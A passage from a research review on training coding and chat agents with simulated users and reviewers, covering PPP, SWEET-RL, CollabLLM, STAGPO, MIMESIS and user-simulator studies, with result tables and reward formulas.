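| Trained without the personalisation reward | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| Trained with the task reward alone | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |

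The full reward raised all three scores. But the agent trained with the task reward alone was just as good at finding the right functions, so the rewards for pleasing the user improved the agent's questions but not its localisation. Training with the task reward alone also made the agent less likely to follow users' preferences than it was before training. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who wants questions in JSON, a structured data format. An agent trained without the personalisation reward complied almost every time at first, but only about 30% of the time by the end of training.

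The two user-centred rewards also conflict. Removing either one raised the score for the other, perhaps because some preferences call for more questions and others for fewer.

The comparison with GPT-5 is uneven because the PPP agent had trained on the measures in the last two columns and GPT-5 had not. The proactivity score also depends partly on whether the agent gets the task right, since a wrong answer without a question counts as high-effort. The personalisation score leaves out sessions without questions, so an agent gets no credit for correctly asking nothing of a user who wants no questions.

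The agent scored much lower when requests were vague, but asking questions made up part of the difference. F1 was 64.50 with precise requests and 44.11 with vague requests and no way to ask questions. With questions allowed, the PPP agent reached 56.26, which closed about three-fifths of the gap. The paper's introduction presents the rise from 44.11 to 64.50 as the effect of interaction, but the results section attributes it to the difference between vague and precise requests. The second explanation fits the other scores better.

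### Learning when to ask

Before training, the agent asked at least one question in about half of the sessions with vague requests. After training, it asked in all of them but still rarely asked when the request was precise, so it had evidently learned to detect missing information.

During training, the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session, mostly because the agent asked more low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then less common, while high-effort ones stayed rare. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning first to ask more questions and then to ask better ones. Without the proactivity reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing, and the agent relied on the user for things it could have found out itself.

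A preliminary experiment shows how strongly the coefficients affect this behaviour:

| Reward for questions | Questions per session | Good questions per session | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.39% |
| Penalty only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 89.57% |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.72% |

The penalties removed most of the bad questions, but also more than half of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each good question helps and how annoying the bad ones are. The researchers set the coefficients for this tradeoff by hand, and the simulator decided which questions were good. A team that wanted to serve patient users could choose other coefficients and get a very different agent.

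The same agent can also look considerably more or less demanding depending on which model simulates the user and estimates the user's effort. Sun and colleagues had four other OpenAI models play the user for the finished agent and report that its performance varied only slightly. Localisation F1 did stay between 54.66 and 58.06 across all five models, but the proactivity score ranged from 74.85 with GPT-4o to 89.45 with GPT-5. That spread is wider than the gap between the full reward and the version without personalisation.

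### From finding functions to repairing code

To test whether the training carried over to complete tasks, Sun and colleagues had the agent repair the code for the first 100 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ran the official unit tests. With vague requests, its success rate rose from 0.29 before training to about 0.36. It asked 1.8 questions per session on average, up from 0.1.

One of these tasks involved an error in a Python library for astronomy. The vague request mentioned only that removing a column from a time series gave a confusing error message. The agent explored the repository but could not reproduce the error. It then asked which sequence of operations had caused the message. The simulated user explained that the error appeared after someone had changed the list of required columns and then removed one of them. With that information, the agent reproduced and fixed the problem.

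The agent could write the fix once it had the missing information. The results with precise requests suggest that this was typical. When the agent received the original issue in full, its success rate fell slightly, from 0.558 before training to about 0.530 after. So PPP made the agent better at getting information, but there is no sign that it improved the agent's programming, which isn't surprising because the agent edited no code during training. With only 100 tasks, the fall could easily be chance, and the gain with vague requests is uncertain too.

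The simulated user could state the exact sequence of operations because it had access to the whole issue, while a developer who had just seen the error might have needed time to work it out.

### Programmers try the agent

Sun and colleagues also tested the agent with 33 people who had programming experience, most of whom had been coding for more than three years. The 300 sessions covered 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with each of three agents, and participants didn't know which agent they were using. They opened with a short request, answered the agent's questions, asked for changes and decided when to stop.

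| Agent | Overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 3.45 | 70% |
| PPP agent | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

Participants preferred the PPP agent to the model it started from, although both resolved almost the same share of problems. They rated it nearly as highly as GPT-5, which resolved far more. This supports the idea that PPP mainly taught the agent to interact, and that people value interaction for its own sake. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with about 35% for the other agents, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases.

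However, the agent asked real people more high-effort questions than either of the other agents, although such questions had been rare in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated users estimating effort differently from real ones. A language model with the issue in its prompt can immediately find an answer in 194 words, while a person has to read the issue, understand it and type a reply. Participants also complained that some questions were generic or repetitive, and that the agent sometimes repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The agent receives a penalty of 0.1 when a UserVille user says "I don't know", which may be too small to teach it to move on.

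The participants had better information than most developers. They could see the full problem description and the reference patch, the change that solved the problem in the real project, while the simulated user had only the description. The participants could therefore answer detailed questions about the patch and steer the agent towards it. That may be one reason why even the untrained model resolved 70% of problems with people but only 29% with a simulated user, though the two figures may not be based on the same check. With developers who don't know the solution, the PPP agent's questions might be harder to answer and less useful.

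The participants were also paid to work on someone else's bug, and none of them had to maintain the result. Their ratings suggest that training with simulated users can make an agent more pleasant to work with. But the researchers didn't train a second version of their agent on human feedback, so the ratings don't show whether the same amount of training on real reactions would have done more.

### Working out which question helped

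PPP gives one reward to a whole session, so useful and useless questions in the same successful session get the same credit. Two projects from early 2025 tried to distinguish them. Their models are old, but the methods are still relevant.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark with 10,000 training tasks in Python programming and another 10,000 in web design. In the Python tasks, the agent gets a short description of a function and has up to ten exchanges with a simulated user before it must submit its code. The simulated user sees the reference code and answers questions about it in plain language. The agent succeeds only if its function passes ten hidden unit tests. ColBench is still in use, for instance in *EAU* (2026), a method for training agents that serve users.

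The researchers first trained a critic, a model that judges each of the agent's turns. The critic can see the reference code $c$, which the agent can't. It scores a turn $a_t$, made up of $L$ tokens, by how much more likely those tokens are under the critic than under a frozen copy of the original model:

$$A(o_t,a_t,c)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{critic}}(a_t^{l}\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^{l}\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}$$

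Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far. The critic learns from pairs of sessions on the same task to give a higher total score to the session that earned the higher reward. Then, at each turn, the agent proposes 16 replies, the critic ranks them, and the agent learns to prefer a reply from the top half over one from the bottom half.

If the reference code checks for an empty list, for example, the critic can rate "what should happen when the list is empty?" as a good question before the agent writes any code. Without the reference code, the critic has less basis for judging the question, and hiding the code lowered the trained agent's success from 40.4% to 31.2%. An ordinary LLM judge was of limited use because a reply's length and format could skew its judgement of whether the reply helped.

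| Llama-3.1-8B on the Python tasks | Success |
|---|---|
| Must answer immediately | 6.9% |
| Can ask questions | 22.4% |
| Trained to imitate successful sessions | 28.2% |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse sessions | 34.4% |
| Trained with SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Letting the agent ask questions more than tripled its success rate without any training. Training then nearly doubled that rate, to the level of GPT-4o. These results don't show how much of the gain from training came from asking better questions, because the agent may also have become better at writing short Python functions. Testing the trained agent with the complete description from the start would help to settle this.

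The simulated users in ColBench are also unlike most developers, because they already have the finished program. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the result, but they give the simulated users the program because it makes the simulation and scoring more reliable. An agent trained on ColBench therefore gets no practice with users who haven't yet decided how the program should handle some cases, such as an empty list.

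*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns. The score for each continuation combines task success, a length penalty, and an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the assistant is. The reply's reward is the average score over several continuations. A question that doesn't immediately improve the program can therefore earn a high reward if it leads to a better program two turns later.

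In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks which method to use for splitting the text, and its final program passes all the tests. A judge that looks only at the immediate reply prefers the original model's answer because it seems more complete.

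On the coding task, though, training changed the conversations much more than the programs. The judge's interactivity rating rose from 22.0 to 52.0 out of 100 for the most interactive version of the model. The share of tests its code passed rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, or to 14.0% with another training method. Simply telling the original model to ask questions raised the pass rate to 11.0%. These models were weak programmers, so knowing what the user wanted didn't help much when they couldn't write the program.

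Training on the coding task also made a model more likely to ask for clarification on other tasks. Wu and colleagues gave the trained model questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. The PPP agent was better at not asking questions when it already had the information it needed. It trained on precise requests as well as vague ones, and lost reward for questions that took the user effort to answer.

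Wu and colleagues also tested their method with 201 people writing blog posts, stories and personal statements. Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model and spent 10.4% less time on the task. This is often cited as evidence that training with simulated users helps real ones, but none of the participants wrote or reviewed code.

### Users who say more, and users who say less

Simulated users can make an agent's job harder than real users do. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents in eight environments, which include travel planning, customer service and guessing games, but no software engineering. They replaced the simulated user with people in two of the guessing games. In one, where the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, the smaller model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The simulated user, GPT-4o, mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe",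 while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints.

This seems to contradict the customer-service studies, in which people were the more difficult partners. The difference probably comes from the situation. People playing a guessing game want the other player to guess correctly and lose nothing by giving a hint, whereas a developer with a broken button wants to get back to work. Still, a simulated developer could be either more or less helpful than a real one.

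Qian and colleagues also compared two models as the simulated user during training. Agents trained with GPT-4o generally did better than agents trained with the smaller and cheaper Qwen3-32B. But GPT-4o also played the user in the final test, and the researchers think the agents' familiarity with it probably explains the improvement. Suh and colleagues (2026) have since compared simulators under more controlled conditions in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

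If real users leave things out, it seems natural to train agents with simulated users who do the same. In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested this on customer-service and booking tasks in *Not Every User Says It All*. They replaced randomly chosen sentences in an ordinary cooperative simulator's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user didn't know which sentences the agent had missed. The method keeps the user's knowledge and goals the same and changes only how much reaches the agent.

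Training with incomplete replies didn't make the model better at handling them. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained with complete replies, succeeded in 53.9% of the customer-service tasks, but only 41.2% when the researchers hid each sentence with a probability of 40%. A model trained with equally incomplete replies succeeded in 39.2% of the tasks under those conditions and 47.1% with complete replies. On the booking tasks, the two models performed about equally, whether replies were complete or not. Mixing complete and incomplete replies during training didn't reliably help either.

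A prompt that warned the agent about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a sentence was hidden, but success on the booking tasks changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues then went back to 150 places in these conversations where a detail appeared to have been lost, and tried different continuations. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11 points. Asking once, at the right moment, for the reply to be repeated recovered 41% of that gain, though only 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking every time something was hidden recovered 12%. The agents could ask for missing details but didn't know which one the task depended on.

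To teach them this, the researchers developed a method called STAGPO. Before each turn, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and what its latest actions achieved. Training then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, it adds a second term to the usual GRPO advantage $A_i$:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma},\,-3,\,3\right)$$

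$G_{i,t}$ is the attempt's final reward, reduced slightly for each remaining turn, $\bar G$ is its average over all turns in the same situation, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards for the task. In the Save-button session, two attempts might both reach a turn where the agent knows that the button should turn grey but not when. If one agent asks and succeeds while the other guesses and fails, the question gets credit that it wouldn't get from comparing whole sessions alone.

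When simulated users gave incomplete replies on the booking tasks, STAGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 74.8% to 81.5%. The model reached 80.8% in the same test even when STAGPO had trained it only with complete replies. So nearly all of the improvement came from giving credit to the right turns. Practice with difficult users added less than a point, though it added about four points for a smaller model. On customer service, STAGPO was only one point ahead of the best alternative.

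This is a reason to be wary of correcting overly helpful simulated developers by making them terse, though the experiment involved no real users and wasn't closely related to coding. The agents saw a marker wherever a sentence was missing, whereas a developer who forgets to mention an error message doesn't mark the omission. A coding agent can also look for missing information in the repository, which might make practice with terse users more useful.

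### A simulated teacher for writing code

The clearest improvement in programming itself comes from simulating a teacher rather than a user. Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Agent-RLVR* that an agent learns little from tasks it almost never solves, so they gave it a teacher. The agent first tries to fix a GitHub issue on its own, and unit tests check the result. If it fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes guidance, such as a plan, an explanation of the error, or a pointer to the file that needs changing, and the agent tries again. If the new attempt passes the tests, training favours it over the failed one.

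The teacher helps only during training and doesn't affect the reward. In the Save button example, it might tell the agent to look at the function that handles clicks, but the agent would get no reward unless its repair passed the tests. A flattering or mistaken teacher can therefore waste an attempt, but it can't get a bad repair accepted.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 9.4% of SWE-bench Verified before training on 817 tasks and 22.4% afterward. Both scores are low by current standards, but the model must have become better at finding and fixing bugs, because in both tests it received the complete issue and had no user to question.

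Most of the rise from 9.4% would have happened without the simulated teacher, through practice on tasks with tests that check whether a repair works. Training without the guidance reached 19.8%, and imitating successful attempts reached 20.8%. The 2.6-point gain from guidance could be chance, since Da and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Some of the training attempts also came from Claude itself, so the Qwen model may have improved partly by imitating a stronger programmer.

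## Do the gains hold up with real people?

The programmers who tried the PPP agent preferred it to the model it started from, but they had no version trained on human feedback to compare it with. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on simulated feedback and another on human feedback, then have people judge the results. Researchers first ran tests like this on chat models, where the feedback is just a choice between two answers.

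### Simulated preferences in chat

AlpacaFarm (2023) replaced crowdworkers with prompted language models that read an instruction and two answers and picked the better one. Because people often disagree about such choices, its developers used several models and prompts and flipped a quarter of the choices at random. They then compared several training methods, first using simulated preferences and then using about 10,000 human ones. The methods ranked in almost the same order both times, so researchers could use the cheap simulated labels to find the best method.

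Labels can be less accurate when they are used to rank training methods than when they are used to train a finished model. If simulated preferences made every method equally worse, the ranking would stay the same, but users would get a worse assistant. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared models trained on AI and human labels in *RLAIF* (2023). Human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to one without preference training 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%, so the substitution made very little difference for short texts.

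Mistakes in simulated feedback could do more harm with agents, because a simulated developer's reply changes the rest of the session, whereas a preference label only compares two finished answers. If the developer wrongly accepts a broken Save button, the agent doesn't get to practise fixing it.

A 2019 experiment by Carroll, Shah and colleagues is closer to this situation. They trained agents to play Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players run a kitchen. Agents that practise with other agents can settle on habits that confuse human partners, but an agent that practised with a model of human play coordinated well with real people.

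### One assistant, four simulated users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, published in May 2026, applies this idea to conversation. Suh and colleagues trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, with four different simulated users. They kept the scoring and the training algorithm fixed. All four simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

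- The plain role-player gets a prompt and a summary of what the user wants, and writes all the messages.
- The role-player with real openings starts with a message that a real user sent, then writes the rest.
- The role-player with personas also starts with a real message, but its prompt varies. It may be impatient, type carelessly or ask for things the assistant can't do.
- The fine-tuned simulator starts with a real message too. It learned to write the rest from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

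After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two judge models rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The judges knew the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out. All attempts in a GRPO group faced the same persona. Otherwise, an attempt could have received a negative advantage just because it was paired with an impatient user.

Suh and colleagues tested the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out of WildChat. The assistant is given the conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three judge models not used in training check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

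| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant, and the simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. But the role-player with both real openings and personas produced well over half of the fine-tuned simulator's improvement over the untrained assistant, so a team without thousands of recorded sessions could still get much better results than with the plain role-player.

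Teams that have recorded conversations may not need a simulator. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant to write the next reply at points in recorded WildChat conversations, with the same judges scoring each reply. It met 61.0% of the requirements, about as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and more than the ones trained with role-players. This method has an advantage on WildBench, because the test has the same format as the training. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than the one trained on recordings, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. So the simulator probably helps mainly by teaching the assistant to steer a conversation, though the measured gain is small.

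### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Participants chose a topic they knew something about. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants, picked the better one and explained why, and the conversation continued from their choice. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

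| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People showed no preference for the assistant trained with the plain role-player over the one with no such training. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, though it still lost about four comparisons in ten. Participants tended to describe it as more personal and more aware of context, but some found its writing too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. Participants often praised the assistant trained with the role-player for thorough, tidy drafts but complained that it was stiff and relied on bullet points.

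This is good evidence that the simulated user affects whether training helps real people, but it's less clear which part of the simulator made the difference. The fine-tuned simulator was given real opening messages, while the plain role-player invented its own. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the share of requirements met by 3 points. The assistants trained with the two better role-players might also have beaten the untrained assistant, but real people never tried them.

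After the first turn of the test, each assistant also has to continue from a reply that the other may have written. The win rates therefore measure which assistant gives the better next reply, and are weaker evidence of which would handle a whole conversation better alone.

### Trying the assistants with other simulators

As a cheaper check, Suh and colleagues propose pairing each assistant with simulated users that weren't used in its training. They added another simulator for this, fine-tuned on different conversations with newer OpenAI models. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

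| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants would have looked equally good if the researchers had tested them only with the plain role-player. When tested with the new fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator led the one trained with personas by 6 points. Suh and colleagues also found that its lead over the assistant trained with real openings widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator grew longer, so a short test could miss much of the difference.

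The paper suggests testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained with as a practical proxy for testing with real users. These tests identified the best assistant but were misleading about the worst of the trained ones. When tested with the new simulator, the assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 11.9 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two.

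One likely reason is that the judges in this test also supplied the reward in training. An assistant can learn what those judges score highly, which helps it whichever simulator plays the user. On WildBench, where other models judged the replies, the same assistant's lead over the untrained one was much smaller. The human study also covered only writing, so the assistant may have improved on other topics. Still, doing well with an unfamiliar simulator doesn't guarantee that people will notice an improvement.

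### A bigger model helps only one kind of simulator

Suh and colleagues tested whether a stronger model would improve the simulated user. In the role-player with personas, they replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 57.7% before. Neither change was statistically significant in direct comparisons.

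With fine-tuned simulators, size did help. The assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements when the simulator had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. Most of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but doesn't behave more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model learns real users' behaviour more accurately. The larger fine-tuned simulators did predict users' messages better. The suggestion about role-players agrees with the customer-service finding that more capable models aren't reliably better at playing people. However, the largest role-player here had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

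### What this says about code

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest for creative writing (12.9 points), followed by role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). It was not statistically significant for mathematics or for coding and debugging.

Suh and colleagues suggest that such tasks usually have a correct answer, so the result depends much more on how well the assistant solves problems than on how it deals with the user. This fits another of their results, in which the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was not significantly better than even the untrained one at meeting the requirements that concerned correct code. Similarly, training with simulated users didn't help the PPP agent repair code when it already had the complete issue.

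WildBench may also fail to measure what an assistant learns from a simulated developer. If it contained the Save-button session, the assistant being tested would receive the conversation up to the last message, in which the developer asks for the button to turn grey during a save. The judges could check whether its reply makes the button grey, but not whether it would have asked about this earlier or waited before committing, because another assistant wrote the earlier replies. Suh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the benchmark can't reward clarifying questions in earlier turns.

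The benchmark has further limits for code. Its judges read the replies without running any code, so they can miss bugs that appear only in use. Its tasks come from chat, where the assistant can't search a repository or run commands. The assistant was also very small, and a clear picture of what the user wants helps little if the model can't write the program. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a real difference.

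Both explanations may be partly right. The choice of simulator seems to matter little for the code a small model writes once someone has stated the requirements. PPP's gains with vague requests suggest that the choice could matter more when the model has to find out the requirements, which WildBench doesn't test. The conversations with other simulators do start from the opening message, but the paper doesn't report their scores by subject. The human study can't settle the question either, because it tested writing, which the researchers chose partly so that participants wouldn't need specialised skills such as Python programming.

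### Simulators that rate the assistant privately

Two later papers build on this work. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues start from the fact that users don't always say what they think. In the Save-button session, the developer might be annoyed about the early commit but write only "now make it grey while it saves". A simulator trained only on messages would learn the request and miss the annoyance.

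Their simulator therefore writes a private evaluation before each message. The evaluation contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instructions, and a label of critique, praise or neutral. Critique and praise labels come with a few words on what is being criticised or praised. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 model with up to 27 billion parameters on about 130,000 WildChat conversations to produce both the evaluations and the messages.

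WildChat doesn't record what its users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the evaluations that the simulators learned from. It inferred each user's opinion from the conversation up to and including the user's next message. About 14% of the inferred reactions were critiques and 1% were praise.

Naous and colleagues then compared the simulators' private ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing with the ratings given by the people who took part. The 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the participants' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 for the simulator and 0.34 for the prompted model, and the difference was not significant. The simulators' private ratings are therefore better than a small prompted model's, but still only a rough guide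 to people's opinions.

Finally, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several 4-billion-parameter simulators. The reward came either from a separate judge model or from the simulator's own ratings. The last column gives the share of WildBench's requirements that the assistant met, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
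| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted role-player | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted role-player | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with private evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with private evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The clearest benefit is that using the simulator's own ratings cut the computation for training by more than half, because it removed the separate judge. The benefit for the assistant is less certain. The best combination gained almost 13 points in total, only 1.6 more than the ordinary role-player. The reported margins cover repeated sampling from each finished assistant, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

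The last two rows may also slightly favor assistants trained with the simulator. Gemini wrote the evaluations that the simulator learned to imitate, and it also judged the finished assistants, so assistants trained on the simulator's feedback may have learned to produce work that Gemini rates highly.

Naous and colleagues call their findings consistent with those of Suh and colleagues. The simulators rank in the same order in both studies, but the size of the effect differs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and real openings, Suh and colleagues gained 4.3 points with a role-player and 9.4 with a fine-tuned simulator. For Naous and colleagues, the role-player provided most of the possible gain. They used different models and rewarded each turn instead of the whole conversation, which may have made the assistant easier to train with any user. The value of a realistic user appears to depend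 on the rest of the training method. Since a model judged all of these assistants, the results also don't show whether people would notice a difference of a point or two.

### MIMESIS and its nine simulated examiners

Phan and colleagues aimed for realism in a different way, by training their simulator, MIMESIS, on 21.2 million examples of people's next messages. They then added 2,155 conversations with users' own reports, rather than Gemini's guesses, about why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply.

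In the last stage, MIMESIS was trained on 13 kinds of difficult behaviour in customer-support scenarios, including judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, and refusing to answer questions. Developers do all of these things too, but none of the agent's training involved software projects.

The researchers trained an agent with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS as the user in five environments, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion, and tested it in those and three others. For comparison, they trained the same agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. Nine other language models played the users in the test.

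The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine. Its average score was 29.54, against 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. The gains ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 as the user to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The results behind these averages are mixed. With a simulator called Ditto-8B as the user, training with MIMESIS raised the persuasion score from 42.5 to 63.5, but the customer-service score stayed at 14.55 and the travel-planning score fell from 14.5 to 11.7. Customer service and travel planning are probably more like a coding session than persuasion is, since in both the agent has to carry out what the user wants.

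The coach described earlier, which writes notes on the agent's responses, added a further 1.6 points on average. For each token $k$ of a response, the method compares two probabilities. The agent gives the token the probability $p_k$ when it sees only the conversation and the response so far, and $q_k$ when it also sees the coach's note. The method then calculates

$$\Delta_k=\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

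$\Delta_k$ is positive if the note makes the token more likely and negative if the note makes it less likely. Training reinforces the token with weight $\sigma(\beta\Delta_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight responds to $\Delta_k$. If the note is "let the user try a change before committing it", the tokens of the commit command would get a low weight. This part of the training would still reinforce them somewhat, since it never directly lowers a token's probability. Any penalty would have to come from the ordinary GRPO reward.

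MIMESIS passed a broader test with unfamiliar simulators than the one in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Its agent was also rewarded for the tasks themselves rather than for a judge's general impression of helpfulness, which may make it less likely to learn a judge's tastes. But all nine users in the test were language models. The plain role-player's assistant also improved with unfamiliar simulators, and people didn't prefer it, so MIMESIS's agent still needs to be tested with people.

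### Must a good training partner resemble a person?

Suh and colleagues trained their best assistant with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. This seems to conflict with the customer-service study, in which four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters all scored below GPT-4o on the User-Sim Index.

The comparisons differ, which may explain much of the conflict. Suh and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same underlying model, while the index compared specialised models with much more capable general ones. The setting also matters. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on open-ended chats, then used it to train an assistant for the same kind of chat. A simulated customer in τ-bench must follow long, detailed instructions, which they expect a simulator like theirs to struggle with. A simulated developer would have the same difficulty, because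 it may have to keep track of an issue, a set of changes and a long session.

An index can also give weight to qualities that don't matter for training. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of likeness with the quality of the resulting assistants. Similar meaning, similar message length and ending the conversation at the right point were broadly associated with better assistants, but average word length and capitalisation were not. The role-players almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them would rarely encounter a user who leaves satisfied or gives up.

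On a five-part version of the index that leaves out the survey ratings, MIMESIS scored 80.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 76.7. MIMESIS was no better at matching people's communication style. Its largest advantage was in reproducing how often the agent succeeds with real customers, with an average error of 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. It also reacted to the agent's mistakes more like people do. These results suggest that a simulator used for training should make the task as hard as real users do, even if it doesn't sound much like them. But the two simulators differ in many other ways, so one comparison can't establish which difference helped the agent.

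A simulated developer who writes "still broken" convincingly may be less useful to a coding agent than one who notices the right faults and withholds the right details. *SWE-WhatIf* designed its intent model with this in mind, but used it to evaluate finished agents, not to train one.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained one version of a coding agent on simulated feedback and another on feedback from real developers, then tested both with developers. The PPP study has no version trained on human feedback, and the Qwen team's study has none trained on simulated feedback.

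The test would be feasible. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, which gave margins of error of about 4 percentage points. Their participants took a median of 128 seconds to choose between two replies. If a developer needed 20 minutes to try two versions of a program, 450 choices would take 150 hours.

Training would take the most time from real people. One of Suh and colleagues' training runs used around 100,000 simulated conversations. Their human participants took a median of 78 seconds to write a message, so writing just two messages per conversation would take people more than 4,300 hours. Developers would also have to wait for the agent and try its work. A company that already records its users' reactions could avoid most of this extra work by adding a simulated version of the same training.

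The researchers would still have to decide whether to compare the two kinds of feedback with the same number of sessions or the same budget. Matching the number of sessions would show how much worse, if at all, a simulated session is than a real one, while matching the budget would show which kind of feedback a team should buy. Simulated feedback could easily do worse with equal sessions but better with equal budgets, because the same money buys many more simulated sessions.

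## Do simulated reviewers judge code as developers do?

Training a coding agent also requires judging the code itself. Suppose two agents repair the Save button. One corrects a line in the function that handles clicks, while the other leaves that function unchanged and adds a second one that copies most of it. Both fixes work and pass the tests, but the project's maintainer may well merge only the first. A simulated reviewer can replace the maintainer here only if it would make the same choice.

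### What tests, judges and maintainers can assess

| Quality | Tests | LLM judge | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Yes, in the cases they cover | Faults that show in the text, unless it can run the code | Some faults by reading, more by trying the program |
| Fit with the request | Where the tests match the request | Yes, as far as the request states it | Yes, including aims nobody wrote down |
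| Readability | No | Yes, though its taste may differ from developers' | Yes |
| Project conventions | Only rules that a program can check | Only if it knows the rest of the repository | Yes |
| Security | Attacks that someone wrote a test for | Familiar flaws in the changed lines | Familiar flaws, plus knowledge of how people use the software |
| Cost of later change | No | A guess from the design | A better-informed guess |

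According to the research organisation Epoch AI, SWE-bench checks each patch (a proposed code change) with tests of the fix. It also reruns tests that passed before the change, which catches some damage to the rest of the project. The copied click handler would pass both sets of tests.

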